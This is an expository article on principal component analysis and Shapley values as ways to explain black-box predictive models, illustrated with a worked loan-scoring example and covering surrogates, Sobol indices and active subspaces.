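# Principal component analysis and Shapley values as explanations of black-box models

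## Attributing a black-box decision to its inputs

People use principal component analysis (PCA) and the Shapley value to explain predictive models. PCA finds the directions in which a table of data varies most. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's gains among its members. Applied to a model, it divides one output among the input variables. Both methods turn a long list of variables into a shorter account of which ones matter, but in PCA this depends on how the data spread out, whereas Shapley values reflect what the model does with the variables.

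Most models that need explaining are black boxes. A black box is a model that someone can run on any input but whose workings they cannot see or cannot follow. A lender might buy credit scores from a company that keeps its formula secret. Or the lender might own the model and be able to inspect every part of it, but still be unable to follow how it works because it contains millions of numbers. Attribution methods treat both cases alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, makes no assumption about the model's structure. The model may be a neural network, a collection of decision trees or any other function that turns a list of inputs into a number.

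In attribution, a feature is an input variable, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt. The term has another meaning, which can confuse newcomers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, uses "feature" to mean a basic unit of a network's internal representation.

A model query is one run of the model on one input. The input need not describe a real case, so an explainer can invent an applicant, change one entry on the form and run the model again. Queries take time and sometimes money, so the number of queries is a natural measure of the resources a black-box explanation uses. Queries cannot distinguish two models that return the same output for every input, even if the models compute those outputs differently. Bereska and Gavves compare black-box analysis to behaviourist psychology, which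 studied behaviour and not the mind. They consider black-box analysis practical for complex or proprietary models, but criticise it for giving no insight into the internal decision process.

Explaining a model from only its inputs and outputs can be useful even when its internal workings are readable. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes a user who has learned to read the explanations that come with one type of model, and who has to start again when a better model of another type replaces it. A method that needs only inputs and outputs still works after the change, and it lets the user compare how the old and new models treat the same case.

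### A loan score

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three features, income x₁, debt x₂ and missed payments x₃, with the formula

f = 2x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃

where a higher score is better for the applicant. The features come in different units, so the bank first standardises them: it subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. An income of 0 is then an average income, and an income of 1 lies one standard deviation above it.

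The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the variance is the average squared distance of a feature's values from their mean. After standardising, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Correlation measures how closely two features move together along a straight line, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise in step). Among the bank's applicants, income and debt have a correlation of 0.8, since people who earn more tend to borrow more. Missed payments correlate with neither. The three features are assumed to jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A real count of missed payments would not, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic exact. Under this assumption, if the bank knows only that an applicant's standardised income is 1, its best guess for her standardised debt is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that guess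 instead of the original 1.

Now take an applicant at (1, 1, 1), one standard deviation above average on all three features. Her score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, against an average of 0. The variance of the scores is 2.6, because the squared weights add up to 9 and the correlation between income and debt, which have opposite signs in the formula, subtracts 6.4. About 27% of applicants score below her, so her score is poor but not extreme.

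We don't need a special method to explain a formula this short. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For complex models, they propose using an "explanation model", which is any interpretable approximation of the original. The loan score is useful because we can apply a method as if the score were a black box, then check the result against the formula.

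### What an attribution divides

An attribution is a number given to a feature for its share of the model's output. Sarpong and Commey treat this as one narrow kind of explanation among many. A bank could also explain a refusal without dividing the score into parts, by pointing to similar past applicants or by naming a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

Division needs a starting point. An additive attribution begins from a reference output and adds one number per feature until it arrives at the actual output. Lundberg and Lee start from what they call the base value, the average prediction, which is the best one could do without knowing any feature of the case. For the applicant this gives

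0 + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = −1

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the attributions to income, debt and missed payments. The reference is a choice, and changing it changes the question. If the bank compared her with the customers it had already approved, and their average score were 1, the three attributions would have to add up to −2.

Even with the reference settled, the equation has infinitely many solutions. The triple (2, −2, −1) satisfies it. So does (0, 0, −1), since her income and debt cancel exactly, and someone might reasonably hold that only the missed payments hurt her. Splitting the shortfall into three equal parts also works, though that split would have nothing to do with the model. Requiring the parts to add up therefore rules out very little, and an attribution method is defined by the rule it uses to pick one solution.

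The most obvious rule is to reset one feature at a time to its average and watch the score:

| Query | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Share of the reset feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Income reset | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Debt reset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Missed payments reset | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Four queries recover the weights in the formula, and the shares add up to −1, as they should. This works because each feature's effect in this model doesn't depend on the other features.

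Štrumbelj and Kononenko use an example from Boolean logic to show how badly the rule can fail elsewhere. The expression "1 OR 1" equals 1 because at least one of its two entries is 1. If the first entry is masked, the answer is still 1, so the first entry seems irrelevant. The second seems irrelevant by the same test, so under the rule, neither contributed to the answer. Two earlier general-purpose methods, one of which Kononenko had helped devise, shared this flaw. The same problem can arise in lending. A bank that declines everyone with either heavy debt or missed payments is applying an OR, so for an applicant with both problems, removing only one doesn't change the decision.

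The remedy is to consider every subset of the entries. When both entries are masked, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model outputs 1 with probability 3/4. Revealing either entry, or both, raises that probability to 1. Because the two entries play identical roles, each is credited with half of the 1/4 gain, or 1/8. This credit is the entry's Shapley value, the average effect of revealing a feature over every possible order in which the features could be revealed.

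### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation describes why the model made one decision, such as giving this applicant a score of −1, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. For a linear model the two are nearly the same, since the same short list of weights applies to every case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) justifies local explanations of more complex models on the grounds that these models have no such list, but their behaviour on a single case is easier to describe.

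Even in the loan score, an explanation of one decision can differ from a description of the model. For an applicant with exactly average income, the resetting rule gives income an attribution of 0, although no feature has a larger weight in the formula. A reader who took her explanation for a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores income.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin with a local explanation of a model's prediction for one passenger on the *Titanic*. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes the features are independent given the outcome, so its prediction splits easily into one term per feature. The base rate of survival is 32%, and the model predicts 67% for this passenger. Being female accounts for the whole increase, while travelling third class lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly. These contributions are specific to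 this passenger, and the same model would produce different ones for a man in first class.

For models that are harder to analyze, Lundberg and Lee's explanation model has to agree with the original only near the input being explained. This requirement is much weaker than global agreement, so the explanation may be wrong for other inputs.

### The model and the world

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and it can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a loan officer might tell the applicant that her income and debts together led to the rejection. This sounds sensible but is false, because the score is still −1 when income and debt are both reset to average, giving the input (0, 0, 1).

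An explanation can be faithful even if the model is poor. Suppose missed payments were useless for predicting who repays. The bank's formula would still deduct a point for them, and a faithful explanation would report that deduction. Checking whether the deduction is justified would require records of who repaid. Similarly, the *Titanic* attribution explains how a model arrived at its figure of 67%, but not why women on the ship survived more often than men.

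The confusion arises most easily over cause and effect. Resetting debt to average lifts the applicant's score to 1 under the scoring formula, but this does not show that paying off her debts would make her a safer borrower, or even that her other two entries would stay the same while she did so. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attribution with causation as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. They write that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions.

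### Where the two methods come from

PCA is the older method by half a century. Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, looked for the line or plane closest to a cloud of points, measuring each point's distance at right angles to it. He was reacting against ordinary regression, which predicts one variable and treats the others as exactly known. The regression line depends on which variable is predicted, so the line that best predicts a man's leg length from his height differs from the line that best predicts his height from his leg length. Pearson wanted a fit for cases where every variable is subject to error, so he treated them all alike. The American statistician Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in 1933 and named it. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) reports that the method remained impractical for all but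 trivially small datasets until electronic computers became widely available.

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). Game theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect before them, and Shapley wanted this to include the prospect of playing a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to predictions, treating feature values as the players and dividing the change in the prediction among them. Lundberg and Lee then showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the common standard. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates the approach's wide adoption to their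 paper.

These origins explain the basic difference between the two methods. Pearson removed the distinction between the variable to predict and the variables that predict it, so his method has no place for a model's output. His solution, he wrote, "depends only on a knowledge of the means, standard-deviations, and correlations" of the variables. PCA of the applicants' features therefore requires no model queries. If the bank reversed every sign in its formula or stopped using debt, the principal components of those features would not change.

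Shapley values divide up a model's output, so they cannot be computed without a model. If the bank dropped debt from its formula, the attributions could change even if the applicants stayed the same. Shapley values also depend on the data, because features treated as absent have to be replaced with other values, and the correlation between income and debt will matter a good deal here. PCA uses only the applicants' data. Because the three features are standardised, it works from three variances of 1 and one nonzero correlation.

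## Principal components of the input data

PCA replaces the original features with an equal number of new variables, the principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the features and is uncorrelated with the others. The first has the largest possible variance, the second has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first few components account for most of the variance, an analyst can drop the rest and work with far fewer variables.

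### Computing the components

The data form a table with n rows, one per applicant, and d columns, one per feature. The first step is to centre each column on 0 and, usually, to scale it, as the bank did when it standardised its features.

The next step is to form the covariance matrix S, a d × d table showing how each pair of features varies together, with the variances on its diagonal. For standardised features, S equals the correlation matrix. The bank's matrix has the rows (1, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

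Now let a be a list of d weights, one per feature. The weighted sum has variance aᵀSa. Larger weights would increase this without limit, so PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1. Jolliffe and Cadima show that maximising the variance under this condition leads to the equation

Sa = λa

A list of weights that satisfies the equation is an eigenvector of S. Multiplying it by S only scales it by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides of the equation by aᵀ gives aᵀSa = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the component. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles, and sorting them from largest eigenvalue to smallest puts the components in order. The entries of each eigenvector are the component's loadings.

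The last step is projection, which multiplies each of an applicant's centred features by its loading and adds up the results. Statisticians call the total the applicant's score on the component, but "coordinate" avoids confusion with the loan score.

In the bank example, the variance of a weighted sum is a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + 1.6a₁a₂, which equals 1 + 1.6a₁a₂ because the squared weights add up to 1. The product a₁a₂ is largest, at 1/2, when both weights are 1/√2, which gives the first component a variance of 1.8. If these two weights have opposite signs instead, the product is −1/2 and the variance falls to 0.2. Missed payments, which correlate with neither of the other features, form a component of their own with variance 1.

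Software can skip the covariance matrix and factor the centred table X directly, using the singular value decomposition:

X = ULAᵀ

The columns of A are the loadings, and the product UL holds everyone's coordinates. L is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and the variance of each component is its singular value squared, divided by n − 1. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026), an expository article, describes the data geometrically as an ellipsoidal cloud whose axes are the principal components. The bank's cloud is long in the direction where income and debt rise together, and thin in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

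### Reading loadings and explained variance

| Component | Formula | Variance | Explained variance | Coordinate of the applicant at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 1.8 | 60% | 1.41 |
| Second | x₃ | 1 | 33.3% | 1 |
| Third | (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0 |

Explained variance is a component's variance divided by the total variance, which is 3 here because each standardised feature contributes 1. "Explained" refers to the spread of the applicants' features, not to the loan decisions.

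The loadings show what a component is made of, but the analyst has to name it. The first component here might be called financial scale, since it is high for people who both earn and owe a lot. The third compares income with debt. Jolliffe and Cadima interpret the components of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth in the same way. All the loadings in their first component, which explains 78.8% of the variance, have the same sign, so they read it as overall size. The second, which explains another 16.7%, contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, and they read it as an aspect of shape.

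A feature's loading on a component differs from its correlation with that component. For standardised features, the correlation is the loading times the component's standard deviation, and some software rescales loadings into correlations. Income has a loading of 0.71 on both the first and the third component, but its correlation is 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the third. Squaring these correlations shows that 90% of the variance in income lies along the first component and 10% along the third.

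Analysts often decide how many components to keep by setting a threshold for total explained variance. Jolliffe and Cadima give 70% as a common but subjective choice. With that threshold, the bank would keep two components, which together explain 93.3% of the variance.

### Why variance is not importance

In terms of the components z₁, z₂ and z₃, the bank's formula becomes

f = 2√2 z₃ − z₂

The first component explains 60% of the variance in the inputs, but moving an applicant along it doesn't change her score. The third component explains 6.7% of the input variance and accounts for 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 of the score's variance of 2.6, or 61.5%. Missed payments account for the rest.

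A bank that kept only the first two components would discard most of the information its model uses. Someone with an income of 1, average debt and an average number of missed payments has a score of 2, but rebuilding her features from the two components gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which scores 0. Any difference between a person's income and debt is lost in this way, because the rebuilt values are always equal and cancel in the formula. Our applicant at (1, 1, 1) would lose nothing, but only because her coordinate on the third component is 0.

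The ranking would not be reversed if the bank rewarded debt instead of penalising it. With f = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, the first component would account for 14.4 of the score's total variance of 15.4, and the third would account for none. The components would be the same under both formulas.

Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces a dispute among statisticians over using the leading components to predict an outcome. David Cox objected in 1968 that there was "no logical reason" why the outcome should not depend closely on the least important component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey conceded in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such an outcome, but they trusted nature to be "tricky, but not downright mean." Cook notes that later authors published regressions in which the last few components carried important information.

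Even if Mosteller and Tukey were right about nature, I don't see why their argument should extend to black-box models.

Scoring formulas commonly compare two correlated quantities, such as income and debt. Every such comparison puts weight on a direction in which the data vary little.

Van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, observes that a regression fits badly when an important component is left out, and that the eigenvalues cannot be used to foresee this. *Symmetry-Guided Machine Learning of Spin-Dependent Nonlinear Hall Response* (2026), a physics study, compared how much variance each component explained with how strongly it was associated with the prediction target. Among the first eight components, the strength of this association differed greatly and did not follow the order of variance.

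Researchers who apply PCA to the internal activity of a neural network can make the same mistake. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs perfectly by two properties, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so a plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy property but little trace of the hard one. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), attributes the gap partly to the order in which the network learns the properties and partly to there being more ways to represent a nonlinear property. Neither cause makes the hard property less important to the network's output.

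To learn which components matter to a model, an analyst also needs the model's outputs, for instance to regress them on the components.

### What PCA costs

Forming the covariance matrix takes about nd² operations, and finding its eigenvectors takes about d³. For 100,000 applicants and 100 features, that is about a billion operations and a million operations, respectively, which a laptop can do quickly.

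For larger tables, an analyst who wants only the first k components can use a truncated method, which takes roughly ndk operations. *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) presents a randomised method that reduces the leading term of this count to about nd log k. The paper's basic procedure multiplies the table by slightly more than k random lists of weights (five or ten extra are often enough). The resulting columns are very likely to capture the directions of greatest variance, and an exact method then handles only a much smaller table. When the data don't fit in memory, reading them can take longer than the arithmetic. The randomised method needs only a fixed number of passes through the table, while classical methods need a number that grows with k.

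Scikit-learn's *PCA*, a widely used Python routine, chooses among these methods by the shape of the table. If the table has fewer than 1,000 features and more than ten times as many rows, the routine computes the components from the covariance matrix, which is faster but numerically less stable than a full singular value decomposition. For many larger tables, it uses the randomised method.

None of these methods requires querying the model. The scikit-learn routine accepts the outcome the data are meant to predict as an argument, but its documentation marks that argument "Ignored".

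### Units and signs

PCA depends on the units of the features. If the bank had not scaled the features, and their standard deviations were $30,000 for income, $10,000 for debt and 2 for missed payments, the first component would explain 96.6% of the variance and consist mostly of income. Missed payments would account for four billionths of the total variance. A scoring formula rewritten for the unscaled features would give every loan the same score as before, so the components would change only because of the choice of units.

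Standardising removes the problem but is easy to forget. The three-step recipe in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) centres the data without scaling them, and so does scikit-learn. Standardising also gives every feature the same variance, even one that barely varies. Jolliffe and Cadima consider it reasonable to leave data unscaled when all the features share a unit, as the tooth measurements do.

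The signs of the loadings are arbitrary too. If a satisfies Sa = λa, then so does −a, so one program may report the first component as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and another as −(x₁ + x₂)/√2. In the second version, high earners with large debts have the lowest coordinates instead of the highest. Only the relative signs within a component are meaningful, such as the opposite signs of income and debt in the third. A convention such as making the largest loading in absolute value positive keeps reports consistent.

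### Components that mix every feature

The bank's components are unusually easy to interpret because several loadings are exactly 0. With hundreds of features, a typical component gives some weight to nearly all of them, which makes it hard to name. Sparse PCA limits how many features a component may use, but the component then explains less variance. Jolliffe and Cadima discuss a study of winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere, in which a sparse version of the first component explained 17% of the variance instead of 21%. The sparse version isolated the north–south pressure difference over the Atlantic, while the original also included part of the Pacific.

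Sparse components are much harder to compute. In *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA*, Cheng and Hu (2026) note that finding them is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their basic algorithm tries every permitted subset of features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. They speed it up by ruling out groups of subsets at once and by splitting the features into nearly uncorrelated blocks.

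Their method also keeps the lists of loadings at right angles to each other, which many earlier ones do not. Otherwise, components can overlap and some of the same variance can be counted twice. Components with loadings at right angles can still be correlated. If the bank allowed one feature per component, sparse PCA would return income, debt and missed payments, each with a third of the variance. The loadings would be at right angles and the shares would add up to 100%, but income and debt would still have a correlation of 0.8.

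Bauer (2025) warns in *Beyond Regularization* that forcing too many loadings to 0 can misrepresent the data. He looks instead for groups of features that are uncorrelated with the other groups, since the components then contain zeros without any constraint. The bank's components are so simple because missed payments are uncorrelated with income and debt.

### Curved relationships

PCA uses covariances, which measure only linear relationships. Suppose incomes were spread symmetrically around their average, and debt rose with the square of the distance from that average. Income would determine debt completely, but their correlation would be 0, so PCA on the standardised features would show no relationship between them.

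*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) introduced kernel PCA for such cases. The method uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two applicants, to fill an n × n matrix with the similarities of all pairs. It then centres the matrix and finds its eigenvectors. The result is the same as mapping the applicants into a space with many more dimensions, where curved patterns can become straight, and running ordinary PCA there. Kernel PCA never has to compute this mapping, but its matrix grows with the square of the number of applicants and has 10 billion entries for 100,000 applicants.

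Kernel PCA doesn't provide loadings, because its eigenvectors contain one weight per applicant instead of one per feature. A point in the larger space often corresponds to no possible set of original features, so translating a component back may be impossible. Someone who uses kernel PCA to explain a loan model therefore has to explain the components as well. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, write of the method's "black-box nature". As a remedy, they calculate how strongly a small change in each feature would move the data points along the kernel components, and rank the features accordingly. *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) proposes sparse polynomials of the original features as a more readable alternative.

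### Directions that change from sample to sample

The bank never sees the true correlations, only estimates from a sample of applicants. How far this throws off a component depends on how close its eigenvalue is to the neighbouring ones. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that the angle θ between the true and the estimated direction satisfies

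sin θ ≤ 2 × (error in the covariance matrix) / (gap to the nearest eigenvalue)

where the error is the largest amount by which the estimated matrix can misstate the variance in any direction. The bank's eigenvalues are 1.8, 1 and 0.2, so every gap is 0.8. An error of 0.1 then limits sin θ to 0.25, or an angle of about 14 degrees. If income and debt had a correlation of only 0.2, the eigenvalues would be 1.2, 1 and 0.8. The gaps would shrink to 0.2, and the bound would rise to 1, which permits any angle at all.

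When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, more data don't help to identify their components. Every direction in the plane of the two components has the same variance, so the directions that PCA reports depend on chance variation in the sample. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, test whether two neighbouring eigenvalues are too close to tell apart. They compare a statistical model in which the two are equal with one in which they differ, and penalise the second for its extra parameters. With 1,000 rows, the test favours the simpler model whenever the smaller eigenvalue is less than 21% below the larger. The bank's eigenvalues pass, with relative gaps of 44% and 80%. With a correlation of 0.2, the gaps would be 17% and 20%, and both pairs would fail. Szwagier and Pennec applied the test to several classic datasets, and all but one had at least one pair that failed, sometimes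 among the large eigenvalues that researchers usually interpret.

They advise interpreting such components as a group. The plane or larger space they span can be stable even when the individual directions within it are not. An analyst can then rotate the axes inside that space until the loadings are as simple as possible, without losing any of its total variance. Jolliffe and Cadima caution that the rotated components can look quite different if the analyst adds one more component to the group. In the bank's case with a correlation of 0.2, the group would contain all three components, and rotating them toward simple loadings would recover income, debt and missed payments.

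## Using principal components to relate inputs to outputs

To explain the loan score with principal components, an analyst also needs information from the model, which all of the following methods get by querying it. The most direct approach is to run the model on many applicants and fit a simple formula that predicts its outputs from the components. If the model returns many outputs, the analyst can instead apply PCA to the outputs and measure how strongly each input affects each resulting component. A third method, active subspaces, applies a calculation similar to PCA to the model's gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input.

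### Surrogates fitted on components

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box. To fit one on principal components, the analyst queries the black box on a sample of inputs, computes each input's coordinates on the components and regresses the outputs on those coordinates. The regression gives one coefficient per component, and the loadings turn these back into weights on the original features:

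weight of a feature = sum over components of (loading × coefficient)

For the loan score, the coefficients on the three components are 0, −1 and 2√2. Income has loadings of 1/√2, 0 and 1/√2 on these components, so its weight is 2√2/√2 = 2. The same calculation gives −2 for debt and −1 for missed payments. Using all three components therefore recovers the bank's formula (2, −2, −1). An ordinary regression on the features would also recover it, so PCA changes the result only when the analyst drops a component.

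Dropping the component with the smallest variance, as is usual, leaves the surrogate with weights (0, 0, −1). If the bank then resets the debt of the applicant at (1, 1, 1) to the average, her real score rises to 1, but the surrogate's score for her stays at −1.

Statisticians drop small components because their coefficients are hard to estimate from noisy data. The sampling variance of a coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its component, so it is nine times as large for the third component as for the first. This is a weaker reason when the data come from a black box. A statistician studying repayment records can't choose the applicants, few of whom combine a high income with little debt, but someone who can query the model can invent as many such applicants as needed. Fitting a linear surrogate on k components takes at least k + 1 queries, plus more to check the fit.

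Reducing the number of inputs is more useful when the surrogate takes a long time to learn. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) explained neural networks that predict which of two recipes a person prefers, with "uncertain" as a third possible answer. Each network had learned from one person's rankings of 21 Italian recipes. The surrogate was a short list of logic rules, such as favouring recipes with more vegetables or penalising stewing. A program called ILASP searched for the rules that best reproduced the network's answers, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of recipe pairs it learned from.

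They used PCA in two ways. In the indirect version, they kept only the original features with unusually large loadings in the leading components, which left 15 of 48 features when they used eight components. In the direct version, they gave ILASP the components themselves, then translated the rules back into features. The table shows fidelity, the share of 105 test pairs on which the rules agreed with the network, averaged over ten people.

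| Input to ILASP | Fidelity, 105 training pairs | Time | Fidelity, 190 training pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no PCA | 71.6% | 1 h 42 min | 65.0% | 6 h 10 min |
| Features chosen through 8 components | 73.7% | 16 min | 65.8% | 1 h 53 min |
| 10 components | 72.4% | 13 s | 69.3% | 25 s |

The time saved is very large, while fidelity improves by one to four percentage points. Ten components gave higher fidelity than 5, 15 or 20 at both sample sizes. Fidelity was lower overall with the larger sample, probably because that sample happened to be less similar to the networks' training data.

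Fossemò and colleagues suggest that PCA filtered out noise and let ILASP concentrate on the networks' main criteria. I doubt this, because the PCA used only the recipes, with no information about what the networks relied on. The eight components also explained just 49% of the variance in the recipes.

Another weakness of the direct version is that readers see a shortened form of the rule whose fidelity the experiment measured. Translating a rule back into features kept only those with loadings more than two standard deviations above the average. The direct version also produced fewer than two rules per person on average, compared with five without PCA, at the sample sizes in the table.

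To explain single predictions, the experimenters added random noise to a pair of recipes and queried the network on 105 variants. With moderate noise, fidelity was 80% without PCA, 86% with features chosen through 8 components and 94% with features chosen through 17. Using 17 components also kept more features (34 instead of 15), so it is unclear why it did better. With very little noise, fidelity reached 98%, but the task was easier because the network gave nearly all the variants the same answer. Each local explanation needs its own 105 queries, whereas a global list of rules needs queries only once.

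### Sobol indices

Surrogates describe a model by imitating it. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, instead divide up the variance of its output. The first-order index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average output among inputs that share a given value of the feature. The index is high if this average changes a lot from one value to another.

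If the three loan features were independent, the score would have a variance of 9, and the indices would be 4/9 for income, 4/9 for debt and 1/9 for missed payments. They add up to 1 because each feature acts separately. In a model that multiplies two independent features with mean 0, both first-order indices are 0, since knowing one feature alone doesn't change the expected output. The total index covers such cases by including every interaction that involves the feature:

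Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

Both features in the product have a total index of 1. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction counts once for each feature in it.

The features of the bank's real applicants aren't independent. Someone with an income of 1 has an expected debt of 0.8, so her expected score is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The first-order index of income is then 0.16/2.6, or 6%, compared with 6% for debt and 38% for missed payments. The three add up to about half, even though the formula contains no interactions. *Uncertainty quantification in urban drainage simulation* (Nagel, Rieckermann and Sudret, 2017) cautions that the indices become harder to interpret when inputs depend on each other, because the variance no longer divides cleanly among them. Engineers usually assume that inputs are independent, which is often reasonable for a simulator's physical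 constants but seldom for facts about people.

An analyst can estimate the total indices by querying the model on M random inputs, then redrawing one feature at a time and querying the model again. Half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance, estimates the redrawn feature's total index. With d features this takes M(d + 1) queries, or 101,000 for 100 features and M = 1,000. Perrin, Roustant and colleagues (2020) say in *Functional principal component analysis for global sensitivity analysis* that estimating the indices usually takes more than 10,000 runs. That is too many for a simulator that takes minutes or hours per run, so they fit a surrogate and compute the indices from it.

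### Models with many outputs

Some models return many numbers at once. A flood simulator might give a water depth for every point on a map, and a lender's model might forecast a customer's balance for each of the next 60 months. Neighbouring outputs vary together, so calculating Sobol indices separately for each one would produce a long and repetitive list.

PCA can shorten the list. The analyst queries the model on many inputs and puts the results in a table with one row per query and one column per output. Each row then has a coordinate on each component of the outputs. Such a coordinate is a single number that depends on the model's inputs, so it has Sobol indices of its own. Matieyendou Lamboni and colleagues proposed averaging these indices over the components, weighted by the eigenvalues. The result is the generalised sensitivity index:

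GSIᵢ = (λ₁Sᵢ,₁ + λ₂Sᵢ,₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where Sᵢ,ₖ is the index of input i on component k. Suppose the outputs have two components with eigenvalues 8 and 2, and an input has an index of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Its generalised index is (7.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.74. An unweighted average would have been 0.5.

This definition does not require PCA. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, showed that the index equals the variance an input accounts for, summed over all the outputs, divided by their total variance. Rotating the outputs, as PCA does, leaves both sums unchanged. For example, the two components above could come from two outputs that each have a variance of 5, with the input accounting for 4.9 of the first and 2.5 of the second. The index is then 7.4 out of 10, or 0.74, as before. PCA saves work because a few components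 can replace hundreds of outputs with little loss.

The average does not show that this input accounts for 98% of one output and only half of the other. It also gives more weight to outputs that vary more. As with PCA of inputs, changing the units changes the weights, and an output that varies little gets little weight even if it matters most to the model's users.

Auder, de Crecy and colleagues (2010), in *Screening and metamodeling of computer experiments with functional outputs*, applied the index to the safety of a nuclear reactor. After a leak in the cooling circuit, the safety system injects cold water, which can suddenly chill the hot reactor vessel and crack it. Their simulator had 31 uncertain inputs and returned the water temperature at 512 points in time. A full simulation took several hours, and testing every combination of a low and a high value for each input would have required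 2³¹ runs, about 2.1 billion. They chose 64 of these combinations, enough to estimate the separate effect of each input but not to separate all the interactions between inputs.

Nine components captured 95% of the variance in the temperature curves. The heat that the reactor still produces after shutdown had the highest generalised index, 25%, followed by the flow rate of the injected water at 10% and its temperature at 7%. The separate effects of all 31 inputs accounted for 75% of the variance. Twelve inputs had an index of at least 1%, and only six of them had also stood out in an earlier test in which the engineers changed one input at a time and compared the curves by eye. That test took 32 runs, and the better, component-based method took only twice as many. Because both methods used just two values per input, neither could detect an effect that rises and then falls between those values.

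Faster simulators allow more thorough studies. Nagel and colleagues studied a model of the drains in Adliswil, a Swiss town, that takes eight inputs and predicts the outflow at 601 moments during a rainstorm. They ran it 2,048 times, at about 20 seconds per run. Nine components held 99% of the variance, so they could fit nine polynomial surrogates instead of 601. Each surrogate's error was below 1% of its component's variance. The polynomials are constructed so that the Sobol indices can be computed from their squared coefficients, without running the simulator again.

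Nagel and colleagues found the indices of the components hard to interpret, so they translated them back into indices for each moment of the storm. Their formula takes a weighted average of the component indices and adds a term for the covariance between the input's effects on the components. Without that term, the example with two outputs would give 0.74 for both, when the correct values are 0.98 and 0.5. In the drainage model, the translated indices showed that two inputs mattered most during heavy rain. These are the amounts of water that paved and unpaved areas can hold in puddles and hollows before it runs off.

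### Active subspaces

The gradient of a model, ∇f, is the list of its slopes, one per feature. It shows which small change to an input would raise the output fastest. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, collect the gradients from across the range of inputs in a single matrix:

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

The entry of the matrix C for two features is the average product of the model's slopes with respect to those features. The eigenvectors of C are directions in input space, and each eigenvalue is the model's average squared slope along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is 0, the output never changes in that direction. The directions with large eigenvalues span the active subspace.

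The loan score has the same gradient everywhere, (2, −2, −1), so C has the rows (4, −4, −2), (−4, 4, 2) and (−2, 2, 1). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 9, and the corresponding active direction is (2, −2, −1)/3. Moving one unit along this direction raises the score by 3, while moving at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. The first principal component of the applicants' features is at right angles to the active direction. The active direction determines the score but accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the features.

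The calculation resembles PCA with gradients in place of applicants, except that it doesn't subtract the mean. If it did, every linear model would appear to have no important direction, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Like PCA, the method depends on the units of the inputs, since a slope per dollar of income is much smaller than a slope per standard deviation of income.

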